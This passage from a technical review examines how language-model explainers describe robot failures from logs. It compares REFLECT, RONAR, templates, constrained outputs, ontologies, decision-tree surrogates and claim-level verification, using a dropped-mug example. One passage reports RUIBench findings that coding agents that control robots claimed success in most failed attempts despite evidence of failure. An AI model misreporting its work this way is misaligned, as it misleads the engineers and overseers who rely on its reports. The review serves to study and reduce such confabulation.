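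The package can also describe what the robot saw. Every five seconds, a vision-language model writes a description of the current camera image into /rosout. Images taken at 20 and 25 seconds would miss a mug falling at 21.3 seconds. The descriptions share a stream with messages from the robot's own modules, so the explainer may treat a detail the vision model invented as a measurement unless the prompt keeps the name of the program that wrote each line.

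#### Detectors for known problems

Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana process the sensor data before calling the language model. One program checks /rosout for exceptions and fatal errors, and the monitor described above checks the camera and lidar. When either finds a problem, it sends the language model a short description. The researchers caused seven kinds of fault in a simulated robot: dropped, delayed or corrupted data from each of the two sensors, and a crashed program. Their system identified all seven, while a similar assistant without the monitors identified only two, even after the researchers asked it whether anything was wrong with the data.

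Finding the cause was much harder. The system wrote five diagnostic reports on each fault, and these scored 89% for naming the type of error but 18% for naming its true cause, a program the researchers had planted to disturb the data. They did not treat the score for causes as a main result because real robots don't contain such programs. Still, "the camera images are corrupt" describes a symptom, and an explainer that has to give a cause may well invent one.

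This approach also drops anything nobody wrote a detector for. The mug robot's weak grip was neither a missing frame nor a fatal error, so these monitors would have missed it.

#### Fine-tuning

In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga recorded 75 simulated runs of a robot driving between waypoints at TU Delft and kept only the /rosout messages. GPT-4o wrote answers to questions about the runs, which gave 900 examples after a manual check for errors. Scheltinga used most of them to fine-tune, or further train, a small open model, Mistral 7B.

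Fine-tuning can teach a model how to read logs of this kind, but training can't cover what happens in a later run. The new log still has to go into the prompt, and anything left out of the prompt is unavailable to the fine-tuned model too. The study's claim that fine-tuning gets around short prompts and unreliable retrieval is therefore only partly right.

A fine-tuned model might supply a cause from its training that the log lacks. An earlier workshop paper by Scheltinga and Pek, *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prints a simplified log of a robot that failed to reach its third waypoint. The log shows that the robot could not get a plan, tried its recovery behaviours and gave up. It failed because the waypoint lay inside a known obstacle, which the simplified log does not mention, though the full log may. Obstacles were a common cause of trouble in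 the training runs, so a fine-tuned model could answer "an obstacle" from that pattern alone and be right. But in a fifth of the runs a path led out of bounds, and a log with the same few lines would then need a different answer.

It's hard to tell from these papers whether fine-tuning makes a model invent less. In Scheltinga's study, three language models rated the fine-tuned model's answers for accuracy against the log, giving an average of 6.51 out of 7. But the study mainly compares these answers with versions that GPT-4o rewrote for experts or laypeople, rather than with answers from the same model before fine-tuning. The workshop paper compares GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning and reports clearer references to log messages afterwards, but only for a single run.

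### How REFLECT condenses a run

REFLECT, the 2023 system by Liu and colleagues, summarises a run in layers and then prompts a language model with narrow questions about the run. It is old now, but later systems borrow much of its structure, so it is worth describing in detail.

REFLECT first uses an object detector to find the objects in each camera image and a depth camera to get their positions in space. Fixed rules then turn positions into relations. For example, one object is "inside" another if more than half of its measured points lie within the other's outer shape. For objects whose state can change, such as a fridge, a model that compares images with text picks a state from a fixed list, such as "open" or "closed". The result is a *scene graph*, a network in which the objects are nodes and the relations are links. The robot is also a node, so the graph can show that a pot is inside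 the robot's gripper. To keep the graph small, REFLECT includes only objects that the robot's plan mentions and objects related to them.

REFLECT handles sound similarly. It removes the quiet parts of the recording and gives each remaining clip the highest-scoring label from a list, such as "something drops" or "water runs in sink". It always picks a label, so a sound that isn't on the list will get a wrong one.

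The next layer keeps only the moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or ends, or the robot finishes a subgoal, which is one step of its plan. A template turns each moment into a line of text with the time, the action, the visible objects and any sound. The top layer contains only the observations at the end of each subgoal.

REFLECT then goes through the subgoals in order and asks the language model whether the observations show that each one succeeded. In one run, a simulated robot had to boil water. The model answered "yes" for picking up the pot, putting it in the sink, turning the tap on and off, and picking the pot up again. It answered "no" for putting the pot on the fourth burner, because the gripper was empty and no pot was on the stove. REFLECT then gave the model the key moments up to that point, 44 seconds into the run, and asked what had happened and why. The entry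 for 36 seconds recorded an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping. The model answered that the robot had dropped the pot at 36 seconds on its way to the burner.

That explanation rightly doesn't say why the pot slipped, because nothing in the summary would have supported a reason. In the mug run, REFLECT could probably have reported that the mug fell during the move, but it could not have detected that the gripping force was low, because its summary doesn't include force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is less effective for such low-level control failures.

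If every subgoal passes but the task still fails, REFLECT tells the model that all the actions succeeded and asks what was wrong with the plan. This works well when the plan was at fault, for example when the robot put the pot on one burner and turned on another. But if the model wrongly passed a failed subgoal, the prompt's premise is false, and the model has to find fault with a plan that may have been fine.

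### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues created the RoboFail dataset to test REFLECT. It contains 100 simulated failures that they caused deliberately, ten for each of ten household tasks, and 30 failures from a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. A person steered the arm by remote control to imitate a robot following a plan. Because no controller chose the arm's movements, we can use the real runs to check whether an explanation is true, but not whether it is faithful to a robot's reasoning.

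People judged what share of the explanations were correct and informative. For execution failures, where the plan was sound but an action went wrong, the results were:

| Version | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88.4% | 68.8% |
| Only the observations at the end of each subgoal | 76.7% | 56.3% |
| Summary written by a language model | 55.8% | 37.5% |

In the bottom row, a language model condensed the same sensor data in place of REFLECT's fixed rules. In one run, the robot was supposed to put an egg in a pan but could not pick the egg up because the fridge was closed. The language model's summary mentioned that the robot had tried to pick up the egg and that the gripper stayed empty, but both the summary and the explanation based on it left out the closed fridge. A model writing a summary has to select details before anyone knows the cause of the failure, and a closed fridge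 can seem irrelevant.

Sound also helped. Without it, correct explanations for real execution failures fell from 11 of 16 (68.8%) to 8 of 16 (50.0%), a difference of only three runs. The simulated results are firmer, with 38 of 43 correct for full REFLECT and 24 for the language model's summary.

In simulation, REFLECT got the objects and their states from the simulator instead of recognising them in images. The 88.4% therefore measures how well the system condensed and explained a run with perfect object detection. The real runs used actual detectors, and Liu and colleagues attribute their lower scores to perception errors, although the tasks also differed somewhat. REFLECT still found the right time for 15 of the 16 real execution failures, so it was much better at finding when a failure happened than at explaining why.

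The scores are also a weak measure of confabulation. Groups of three raters compared each explanation as a whole with the one in the dataset and marked it correct, incorrect or unsure, and the majority verdict counted. Nobody checked each statement against the summary. Raters could therefore have marked an explanation correct if it rightly said that the pot fell but added, without support in the summary, that the handle was slippery.

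### What later systems changed

Wang and colleagues kept the layers in their system, RONAR, but added the robot's internal state. One summary describes the surroundings, another gives the numerical positions of the robot's joints and base, and a third covers the plan, including how earlier subgoals turned out. A language model turns these summaries into a running narration. On a home robot, RONAR explained about 11% more failures correctly than REFLECT, which ran without sound because the robot had no microphone. Removing the internal and planning data made RONAR's explanations clearly worse, so both seem worth recording.

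The researchers also measured how often condensing the log misses the failure, which Liu and colleagues did not. RONAR adds up above-average movement in the camera image and the robot's joints, and saves a key moment when the total passes a threshold or the robot moves to a new step of its plan. At the threshold they used, this cut an average run from 1,018 time steps to 30, but only 62% of the failures had a key moment within 1.5 seconds. A much lower threshold kept 251 time steps and still caught only 74% of the failures. Saving a moment only at each new step of the plan kept 12 time steps and caught 57%.

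These misses may happen because some failures involve little movement. A mug sliding out of a gripper, for example, hardly changes the view from a camera across the room. An explanation can still be correct when the exact moment is missed, because a later entry may show the empty gripper. But the accuracy figures for RONAR's explanations don't account for these misses, because the researchers gave the system the moment of failure as one of its key moments in that test.

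RONAR also uses its earlier narration as input for the next part, to avoid repeating itself. This makes the narration smoother to read, but an event invented near the start could carry over into everything that follows. A builder could avoid this by having the explainer reread the log for each answer.

The tagged event log by Sun and colleagues keeps more measurements visible. A fixed program writes it, so what gets left out doesn't depend on a language model. For each movement, the log records whether the hand reached its target and how far away it stopped. For each grasp, it records how far the jaws closed and what lay between them. It ends with each object's apparent location, which makes it easy to see, for example, that the robot moved only one of the two things it had to put in a basket. The original records remain available alongside the log.

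The agent that read this log had earlier blamed a missed drawer handle on a mechanical stop. Across 60 tasks, the number it wrongly declared physically impossible fell from an average of 19.5 to 8.5. The researchers had also changed the rule for which lessons the agent could save, so the improvement can't be attributed to the log alone. Even with jaw widths and distances in the log, the agent still drew the wrong conclusion on about one task in seven.

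## Restricting an explanation to causes found in the robot's records

Even with a good log in its prompt, a language model that writes freely can invent a person who bumped the arm. Some designs prevent this by deciding the explanation's content before a language model writes the text. The table shows how five designs might report the mug run, from strictest to loosest.

| Design | Possible report |
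|---|---|
| Fixed template | "I could not put the mug on the shelf because I was not able to check the shelf." |
| Output limited to log entries | "Failure: entry 3 (21.3 s, gripper width falls to 0 mm). Related: entry 2 (17.5 s, force 4.1 N, specified 6.0 N). Cause: not recorded." |
| Facts derived from an ontology | "The robot dropped the mug during the move. Its grip was weaker than in typical runs." |
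| Decision path from a simplified copy of the controller | "The robot kept moving because the grasp had succeeded and the arm had not reached the shelf." |
| Free text with an instruction not to invent | "The gripper lost the mug at 21.3 s, probably because someone bumped the arm." |

Only the last report contains an invented event, but the first, which was produced without a language model, also gives a wrong cause.

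### Templates

A template is a sentence with blanks that a program fills in from the robot's records. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues used templates for a robot that ran on a behaviour tree and fetched screws for gearbox kits. After a failure, the program filled in "I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [action]" with names from the tree. This sometimes produced clumsy sentences, such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw".

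This sentence can't name an invented object, because both blanks take their contents from the tree. But the programmer wrote the word "because" into the template in advance, so it appears in the explanation of every failure. In the mug run, the shelf check is given as the cause because it was the only leaf that failed, even though it worked properly and found no mug.

A second template in the same study used "assumption checkers", extra nodes in the tree that monitor whether something the robot relies on is still true, such as whether the camera image is up to date. Its explanations state the broken assumption and then the subgoal that the robot will not be able to reach. With a checker for whether the gripper still held the mug, the robot in the mug example could have stopped at 21.3 s and reported, "The gripper is no longer holding the mug, so I will not be able to place it."

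In an online study, 186 people each watched three videos of the screw robot. The robot used a different one of the two templates in each of two videos, and in the third it said only that it could not complete its task. Participants rated the version with checkers higher for intelligence and trust than the version without them, and found its explanations more understandable and better timed. The checkers provided both a better reason and an earlier warning, so the study can't separate their effects.

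The main drawback is that somebody has to foresee each problem. The team added the checkers by hand, and the part of the tree that detects a screw needed six for three actions. Templates also cover only the questions their designers planned for. Love and colleagues describe an earlier explainer that answers "Why are you doing this?" by naming a higher node in the tree, but cannot answer "Why didn't you do that?" Templates are a good choice for failures that a robot can detect directly, such as a lost grip or a blocked camera, and for warnings that have to be right every time.

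### Output limited to log entries

A looser design lets the language model choose which log entries matter but not how to describe them. A program numbers the entries and makes the model answer in a fixed format whose fields accept only those numbers. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every possible token a probability, and the program sets it to zero for any token that would break the format. If the mug log has entries 1 to 6, the model can't answer "7" or "the mug was wet". An ordinary program then prints the chosen entries.

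This restriction would have prevented the most common error by phi4, a small model that cited nonexistent variables in nearly all its explanations of the memory-exercise robot. It also prevents wrong values, because the program copies values such as "4.1 N" straight from the log.

The model can still choose the wrong entry, and if the format requires a cause, it has to supply one. For the mug, it would probably pick the low force, and the printed report would look like a finding. The format therefore needs an option such as "not recorded". Even that may not be enough, since one model in Pathak and Krishna's study chose "cannot be determined" for every failure or almost none, depending on the option's position in the list. A builder should shuffle the options and see whether the answer changes. Field names matter too, because "related entries" is a weaker claim than "cause".

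This design suits a robot whose log covers most things that can go wrong, but whose failures combine them in ways nobody has written a template for.

### Facts derived from an ontology

An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, usually with rules for inferring new facts. The mug log doesn't contain the word "dropped", but a rule could define an object as dropped if the gripper held it at the start of a move and closed to zero width before the move ended. The explainer could then write "dropped" and cite the rule and the log entries that satisfy it.

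*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) combines an ontology with a language model to compare runs of a task. The researchers recorded 18 runs in which a robot arm and a person inspected 12 metal cases for computer drives. For each run, they calculated the number of inspections, the total time and a "cost", which was the number of times the robot was unsure and left a case to the person. They then used rules to infer, for example, that one run had a higher "cost" than another.

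Other rules determine whether a run was typical. For each of the three properties, a program finds the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of the runs' values. With 18 runs, that means at least 13 values. A run counts as typical if all three of its values lie inside their intervals.

Another program turned the inferred facts into text, adding only connecting words such as "and" and "while". The text contained nothing from outside the ontology, but it was hard to read ("'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than…"), and at the most detailed level it averaged 1,789 words for each pair of runs. The team then asked an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to shorten and simplify the text while keeping its meaning. The average fell to 132 words, and the score on a standard readability formula rose from 48 to 85.

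The researchers tested whether the meaning survived by comparing how often each word occurred in the two versions. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the level of detail, where 1 means the same proportions of words. This measure can't detect the most important errors. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would get a perfect score because they contain the same words, and an invented reason of five or six words would barely change the score of a long text. The researchers also looked through the explanations for unexpected content and found one that ran to 941 words, but they did not count wrong or added facts. Their claim that the rewriting preserves accuracy still needs a proper test, and they have not yet run a user study.

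The system compares runs but doesn't diagnose failures. For the mug, it could report that a force of 4.1 N was unusual, a useful clue but not a cause. A builder could add the rule "low force causes drops", but the explainer would then give that cause after every drop with a weak grip, including those where the mug was wet. Writing the vocabulary and rules also takes experts' time, which is easier to justify in a factory, where robots repeat one task thousands of times, than for a robot that does something new each day.

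### A decision path from a simplified copy

The designs described so far need records with meaningful names, which a neural network that chooses actions may not produce. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by training a simpler copy of the controller and explaining the copy. They call the controller a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each state of the world.

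The copy is a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The obvious way to train it is on recordings of the policy at work. But when such a tree makes a small mistake, it can reach a state that isn't in the recordings and then make worse ones. Zhang and colleagues use a method called DAgger, which works in rounds:

1. Train a tree on the policy's recorded choices.
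2. Let the tree act, and note the states it reaches.
3. Record what the policy would have done in those states.
4. Add these answers to the data and train a new tree.

The aim is to find the tree π̂, out of a permitted set Π, with the lowest expected disagreement with the policy:

π̂ = arg min over π in Π of E[*L*(*s*\*, *a*\*, π)]

Here *s*\* is a state, *a*\* is the policy's action in it, and *L* is a penalty when the tree π chooses a different action. The researchers describe their method as needing only observed states and actions, but step 3 requires querying the policy, so a log of old runs alone isn't enough.

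To explain one action, a program follows the tree from its root to the action and collects the conditions along the way. Templates turn this *decision path* into text for the prompt. The rest of the prompt is the same for every question. It describes the environment, defines a decision path and gives worked examples.

The main tests used a simulated rescue mission on a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed one of three strategies: clearing rubble and treating victims as soon as they found them ("rescue"), exploring every room first ("search"), or moving along a fixed route. The researchers had programmed these strategies themselves, so they knew the real reason for each move. GPT-4 wrote explanations from the decision path, from a sample of the agent's states and actions, or from neither. An expert then checked 20 explanations for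 each combination. This is how often they named the right strategy:

| Moves | Decision path | States and actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, when the move also fits search | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, when the move also fits rescue | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission was rescuing people, much as other models assumed that laundry involves a washing machine. The path corrected this by showing, for instance, that a searching agent had checked only for unexplored rooms. The path helped less with details. For longer trips by searching agents, the explanations were right about the strategy 90% of the time but about the destination only 25%.

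The explanations based on decision paths also contained far fewer invented facts than the others, in every category the researchers checked. GPT-4 sometimes invented more facts when given the sample of states and actions than when given neither the sample nor a decision path. The researchers think GPT-4 was more cautious without this information. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might make better use of the raw sample.

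#### What participants noticed

Zhang and colleagues then tested explanations on 29 participants from a university. In one task, participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with explanations based on the decision path than with no explanation, explanations based on states and actions, or the template text of the path itself. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high, although the paper's main text and appendix assign the ratios to different comparisons. Participants did about as well with explanations by a human expert as with those based on the path, but only 16 pairs of predictions differed in that comparison, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

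In the other task, participants chose between two explanations of the same move. They preferred the language model's version of the path to the template text, and the expert's explanations to the language model's version. But they had no clear preference between explanations based on the path and those based on states and actions, though the latter got the strategy wrong more often. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of a different agent.

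Both tasks also asked participants to mark anything false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly associated with the facts GPT-4 had invented. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect inventions, but their data are too imprecise to support that. The estimated odds of a mark were 1.6 times as high when an explanation contained an invention, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, so participants might have been fairly good at spotting inventions or very poor at it. Zhang and colleagues' advice to prevent inventions at the source still seems right, because a reader without the record has little to check an explanation against.

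#### Same action, different reason

A decision tree can copy a policy's actions but choose them for different reasons. Suppose a neural controller grips shiny objects gently, and every shiny object in its training data was also wide. A tree could reproduce all those grips by checking whether the object is wider than 60 mm. "The robot gripped gently because the mug was wide" would then match both the tree and the action, even though the controller never used width. Testing a narrow, shiny mug would reveal the difference, but someone would have to think of that test.

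A builder can at least check that the tree and the policy choose the same action in that state, and withhold the explanation if they don't. Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanation isn't guaranteed to match the policy's real decision process. They argue that the explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, as when people predict what a pet will do by imagining what it wants. That may be enough for someone sharing a corridor with a robot, but an engineer about to change the grip setting needs to know what actually caused the controller's action.

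The decision path also explains only the robot's choices, so it can show why the robot kept moving after 21.3 s but not why the mug slipped. The method can't take camera images as input, and the researchers expect it to work better for choices like going to the kitchen than for a stream of motor commands.

### Stiff wording and fluent rewording

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study preferred a language model's wording to a template, but a study of robot failures found the opposite. *Templated vs. Generative* (LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, 2024) compared templated and generated explanations for a robot with a behaviour tree. To generate explanations, a language model was given the user's question, the whole tree in YAML, a text format, along with its current state and any broken assumptions. Love and colleagues report that participants found the generated explanations less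 understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones.

The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues' template lists every condition on a path through a decision tree, while the templates LeMasurier's group used for the screw robot produce one short sentence with one reason. A language model probably helps most when the templated text is long, like the 1,789-word comparisons of inspection runs, and less when it is already short. If the prompt contains a whole behaviour tree, the model may also add details nobody asked for. The preferences found in the two studies don't show which explanations were correct.

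Rewording can also add a cause that the earlier steps had kept out. Suppose a program supplies the facts that the gripper closed with 4.1 N instead of 6.0 N and that it lost the mug at 21.3 s. A model asked to smooth the wording might write, "The robot dropped the mug because it was holding it too loosely." Most people would find that easier to follow, but "because" adds a causal claim that neither log entry contains. One precaution is to keep any sentence about the cause as fixed text and let the model write only around it. Another is to check the reworded text against the supplied facts.

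### Different designs for different modules

Different modules of a robot can use different kinds of explainer. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each of five modules in a home robot its own. The speech module's explainer covers only one failure, running out of time during a long sentence, so it uses a template. The navigation explainer is a language model that reads filtered log lines and a list of the problems those lines can reveal. The explainer for the module that asks people for help uses a causal model. If a module has failed, a program sends the question to that module's explainer. A language model chooses the explainer only if no module has failed.

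The team recreated 20 situations on the real robot, varied the tasks and questions, and collected 180 explanations from this system and from each of two alternatives. One alternative ran all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers. The other gave all the logs to a single language model. Every version used phi4. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them:

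| System | Named the true cause | Contained a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| One explainer per question | 97% | 7% |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% |
| One model with all the logs | 73% | 28% |

The merged explanations usually named the true cause, but they often added a false one. In one situation, the robot couldn't move because charging disables its navigation. The merged explanation gave this cause but added that the robot's plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. According to the researchers, most of these additions came from the planning module's explainer, a language model that reported faults in plans that had none. A "why" question sent to a module with nothing to explain is another question that assumes a cause. Sending it only to the module that failed avoids the problem.

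The 7% probably understates the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers both built the explainers and chose the test situations. For instance, the speech explainer handles only timeouts, and the only speech failure in the test was a timeout. The one time the system chose the wrong explainer, it replied that it did not have enough information, which is much better than inventing a cause.

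### Free text and unanticipated failures

The least restrictive design gives the model the log and simply tells it not to invent anything. Given this kind of instruction, the model invented almost nothing in the ROS 2 study, but the instruction failed with the public transport robot. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it can't guarantee that a particular answer is free of inventions.

Free text has one advantage over the stricter designs in that it can suggest a cause the designers didn't anticipate. If the mug was wet, no template, log entry or decision path in the mug robot could have identified water as the cause, but a language model writing freely might have told the engineer to check whether the mug was dry. A builder can keep this benefit by asking the model for such ideas separately, after the restricted report, and labelling them as guesses.

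## Checking each statement in an explanation against the log

A builder can also let the model write freely, as long as something checks the text before anyone acts on it. The usual method is to break the explanation into claims and check them one at a time:

1. Split the explanation into single claims.
2. Label each claim by type: event, value, timing, absence or cause.
3. Find the log entries that could support or contradict it.
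4. Compare the claim with those entries, using a fixed rule where possible and a second model where not.
5. Give the claim one of four verdicts.
6. Keep the supported claims, and rewrite, qualify or withhold the others.

A claim is *supported* if the log confirms it, *contradicted* if an entry conflicts with it, and *unrecorded* if no entry bears on it. A claim that one recorded event caused another is *causal but untested*, because a log can show that both events happened and in which order, but not that the second depended on the first.

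### Splitting and comparing

Sentences often include a causal claim along with other claims. *FECT* (2025), a study of AI-generated claims about call-centre conversations, instructs its checking model to split "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery caused the annoyance. "The weak grip dropped the mug" should be split the same way. If the model produces only "the grip was weak" and "the gripper dropped the mug", both claims pass, but whether the weak grip caused the drop is never checked.

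The type of a claim determines what evidence it needs:

| Type | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Event or condition | The gripper lost the mug | Gripper width before and during the move |
| Value | The force was 4.1 N | The number and unit in the entry |
| Timing | The force was low before the mug fell | The time stamps of both entries |
| Absence | Nobody touched the arm | A sensor that would have registered it, and whether it was working |
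| Cause | The low force caused the drop | The order of the two events, then an experiment |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a strict version of steps 3 and 4. Each claim must include a locator that points to a place in the record. A claim about order must point to exactly two distinct events, and a claim about a discrepancy must point to both sides of the comparison. A claim with missing or unsuitable locators fails before its content is checked. A program then tries to check the remaining claims by mechanical comparison, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. The model may accept a paraphrase, but the source must support any added fact, causal explanation or generalisation.

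If the explainer supplies the locators, it may leave out entries that contradict its explanation, so the checker also needs its own search. Searching for similar wording can miss these entries, and the checker may then mark a claim "unrecorded" when the log does contain evidence about it. It's safer to list in advance which sensors are relevant to each kind of claim, so that the checker always looks at the contact sensor when a claim is about someone touching the arm.

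Rules are worth using wherever they fit because they work equally well however unreliable the explainer is. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes this point about robot planning, where a program that tests each plan against the rules of the task blocks invalid plans however many the language model produces. A rule that compares two numbers, such as 4.1 and 6.0, has the same advantage. But someone still has to write the right rule. For example, "width 0 mm means the gripper is empty" works when the object is a mug, but not when it is a sheet of paper, which is thin enough to give the same reading.

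Rules can also refute some causal claims. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which examines how language models diagnose cloud failures, gives annotators a checklist for each proposed cause. They first look for the evidence cited for it and stop if they find none. Later they compare time stamps and mark an error if the supposed cause came after its effect.

### The mug explanation, claim by claim

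The explainer's five statements about the mug get these verdicts:

| Claim | Log entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper lost the mug at 21.3 s | 21.3 s: width falls to 0 mm | Supported |
| The gripping force was below specification | 17.5 s: 4.1 N, specified 6.0 N | Supported |
| A person bumped the arm | Throughout: no external contact | Contradicted |
| The mug was wet | None | Unrecorded |
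| The low force caused the drop | 17.5 s and 21.3 s, in the right order | Causal but untested |

The judgment about the bump assumes that the contact sensor was working and would have detected a bump. The log supports 2 of the 5 statements, so the *supported share* is 40%.

This share depends on how finely the splitter divides the explanation. If it put the loss of the mug and the time of the loss in separate statements, the share would be 3 of 6 for the same explanation. Shares are therefore comparable only between explanations divided by the same splitter.

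Some systems combine the verdicts into a weighted score. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes one for AI agents that investigate software incidents:

*S* = (*G* + *K*) / (*G* + *U* + *ρX* + *K*)

*G*, *U* and *X* are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded and contradicted claims. *K* covers "complementary" claims, which add another view without conflicting with the rest. Claims based on direct measurements weigh more than inferences. The penalty *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, and Kamelhar's tests use 0.5. A report is released if it scores at least 0.80 and rewritten if it scores between 0.65 and 0.80. If it scores below 0.65, the agents collect more evidence.

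With equal weights, the mug explanation has *G* = 2, *U* = 2 and *X* = 1, so *S* = 2/4.5 ≈ 0.44. If the robot had no contact sensor, the bump would be ungrounded instead of contradicted, and the score would fall to 2/5 = 0.40. The explanation scores higher when the log contradicts the bump than when the log has no data on it, which seems backwards. The penalty stops a system from raising its score by ignoring contradictions altogether, but because *ρ* can't exceed 1, a contradicted claim never lowers the score more than an unsupported one of the same weight. A builder could avoid the problem by reporting the four verdicts separately and withholding any explanation with a contradicted claim.

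### What the explanation leaves out

An explainer can raise its supported share by making fewer statements. An explanation that consists only of "The gripper lost the mug at 21.3 s" scores 100%. A second measure, *coverage*, is the share of relevant events in the log that the explanation includes.

Someone has to decide which events are relevant, preferably before reading the explanation. A program could list every error code, every reading outside its specification, every unplanned change in what the gripper holds, and every status report that conflicts with another entry. For the mug run, this gives three events: the low force at 17.5 s, the loss of the mug at 21.3 s, and the SUCCESS from "place" at 24.8 s, when the gripper was already empty. The missing mug doesn't count as a separate event because the engineer already mentioned it in the question. The explanation mentions the first two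 events, so its coverage is 2 of 3.

The missing event matters because an engineer who reads only about the weak grip may fix it and leave a robot that still reports success with nothing in its hand. Such false reports were common in *RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that control robots, where 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. The agents often had evidence that they had failed. On a subset of the tasks, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera frames the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

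With the omission repaired, the mug explanation might read:

> The gripper closed on the mug at 17.5 s with a force of 4.1 N, below the specified 6.0 N, and lost it at 21.3 s during the move. The low force may have caused the drop, but nobody has tested this. At 24.8 s "place" returned SUCCESS although the gripper was empty, and at 25.6 s the camera detected no mug on the shelf. The contact sensor registered no contact with the arm. The robot can't sense water, so it is worth checking whether the mug was wet.

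The statement that the mug was wet stays in the explanation as a suggestion. The statement about a bump is replaced with a report of what the contact sensor registered, which is useful to an engineer who also suspected a bump.

### What a citation shows

An engineer can use the times in the corrected explanation to look up each entry, but they don't show that the explainer got its statements from those entries. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also had a causal effect on it. A model might instead answer from what it learned in training and then look for a passage that matches, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*.

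To test for this, the researchers gave a question and five Wikipedia passages to Command-R+, a model trained to answer questions with citations. They took a short phrase from its answer that it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin" in answer to a question about the biggest penguin. They added the phrase to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about which penguin is the biggest, so a model that relied on content should have had no reason to cite the passage it was added to.

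When the phrase was in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% when the phrase was in a passage the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% when it was in a passage the model had cited for something else.

The paper's conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes further than its experiment supports. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, and ordinary citations may be more faithful. It is also not so absurd to cite a passage about penguins after "Emperor penguin" has been added to the end. The team tested only a compressed version of one model, which is now old. Still, the results show that matching words can be enough to attract a citation, particularly in a passage on the right subject.

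This probably happens often with robot logs, since nearly every entry is on topic and the same few words recur. An explainer could attribute the drop to a weak grip because that is a common cause, then find the force reading at 17.5 s and cite it. In the mug run, the citation would be correct and the engineer could use it. The same approach could mislead the engineer in the next run, where the grip may be fine but the log will still contain a force reading to cite.

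*ASTRA* (2026) describes a system that resolves trouble tickets for wireless network equipment. Its prompt tells the model to quote at least one log line for every finding and, if the cause is unclear, to write that the logs alone can't determine it. Both instructions are sensible, and a program can easily check that a quoted line exists. But when similar old tickets are available, the prompt also includes their root causes and tells the model to check whether the new log fits the pattern. The model could then take the cause from an old ticket and look for a line to quote in support of it.

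A builder can test for post-rationalisation without running the robot again. Wallat and colleagues point out that if the relevant information in a source changes, a model that relied on it should change its statement or use other evidence. The builder could therefore change the grip force from 4.1 N to 6.2 N in a copy of the log and ask for a new explanation several times, since answers vary. If the explainer still gives a weak grip as the cause and cites the entry at 17.5 s, the entry didn't produce the claim. This tests only how the explainer uses the log. Finding out whether the low force made the mug fall takes a different experiment.

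Sometimes the statements that least need citations are the ones that get them. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how long a character was in a coma. The answer cites sources for the word "novel" and the book's title, but not for the duration, "three months". An explanation that gives precise times for the gripper but none for the bump has the same defect, which a reader may not notice. Requiring every claim to carry either a log time or the label "not in the log" would make the omission visible.

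### A language model as the checker

Some claims can't be checked with a rule, so a second model has to check them. The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from medicine. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five passages from them. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini judged to be refuted, up to three times. People audited all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini flagged on the first pass, whereas most studies of such systems assume the checker's verdicts are correct.

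Only 284 of them (47%) were real errors, and another 235 agreed with the guidelines. The other 87 were correct according to a different source or followed a different version of the guideline. A claim about a robot can similarly be true of an earlier version of its software.

False alarms did damage because the system rewrote the flagged claims. Of 75 distinct correct claims that the checker flagged, 15 became wrong when rewritten. Of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the correction step. When checking against a log, it seems better to have a program copy the right number from the entry, and delete or label any claim that has no entry, than to ask the model to try again.

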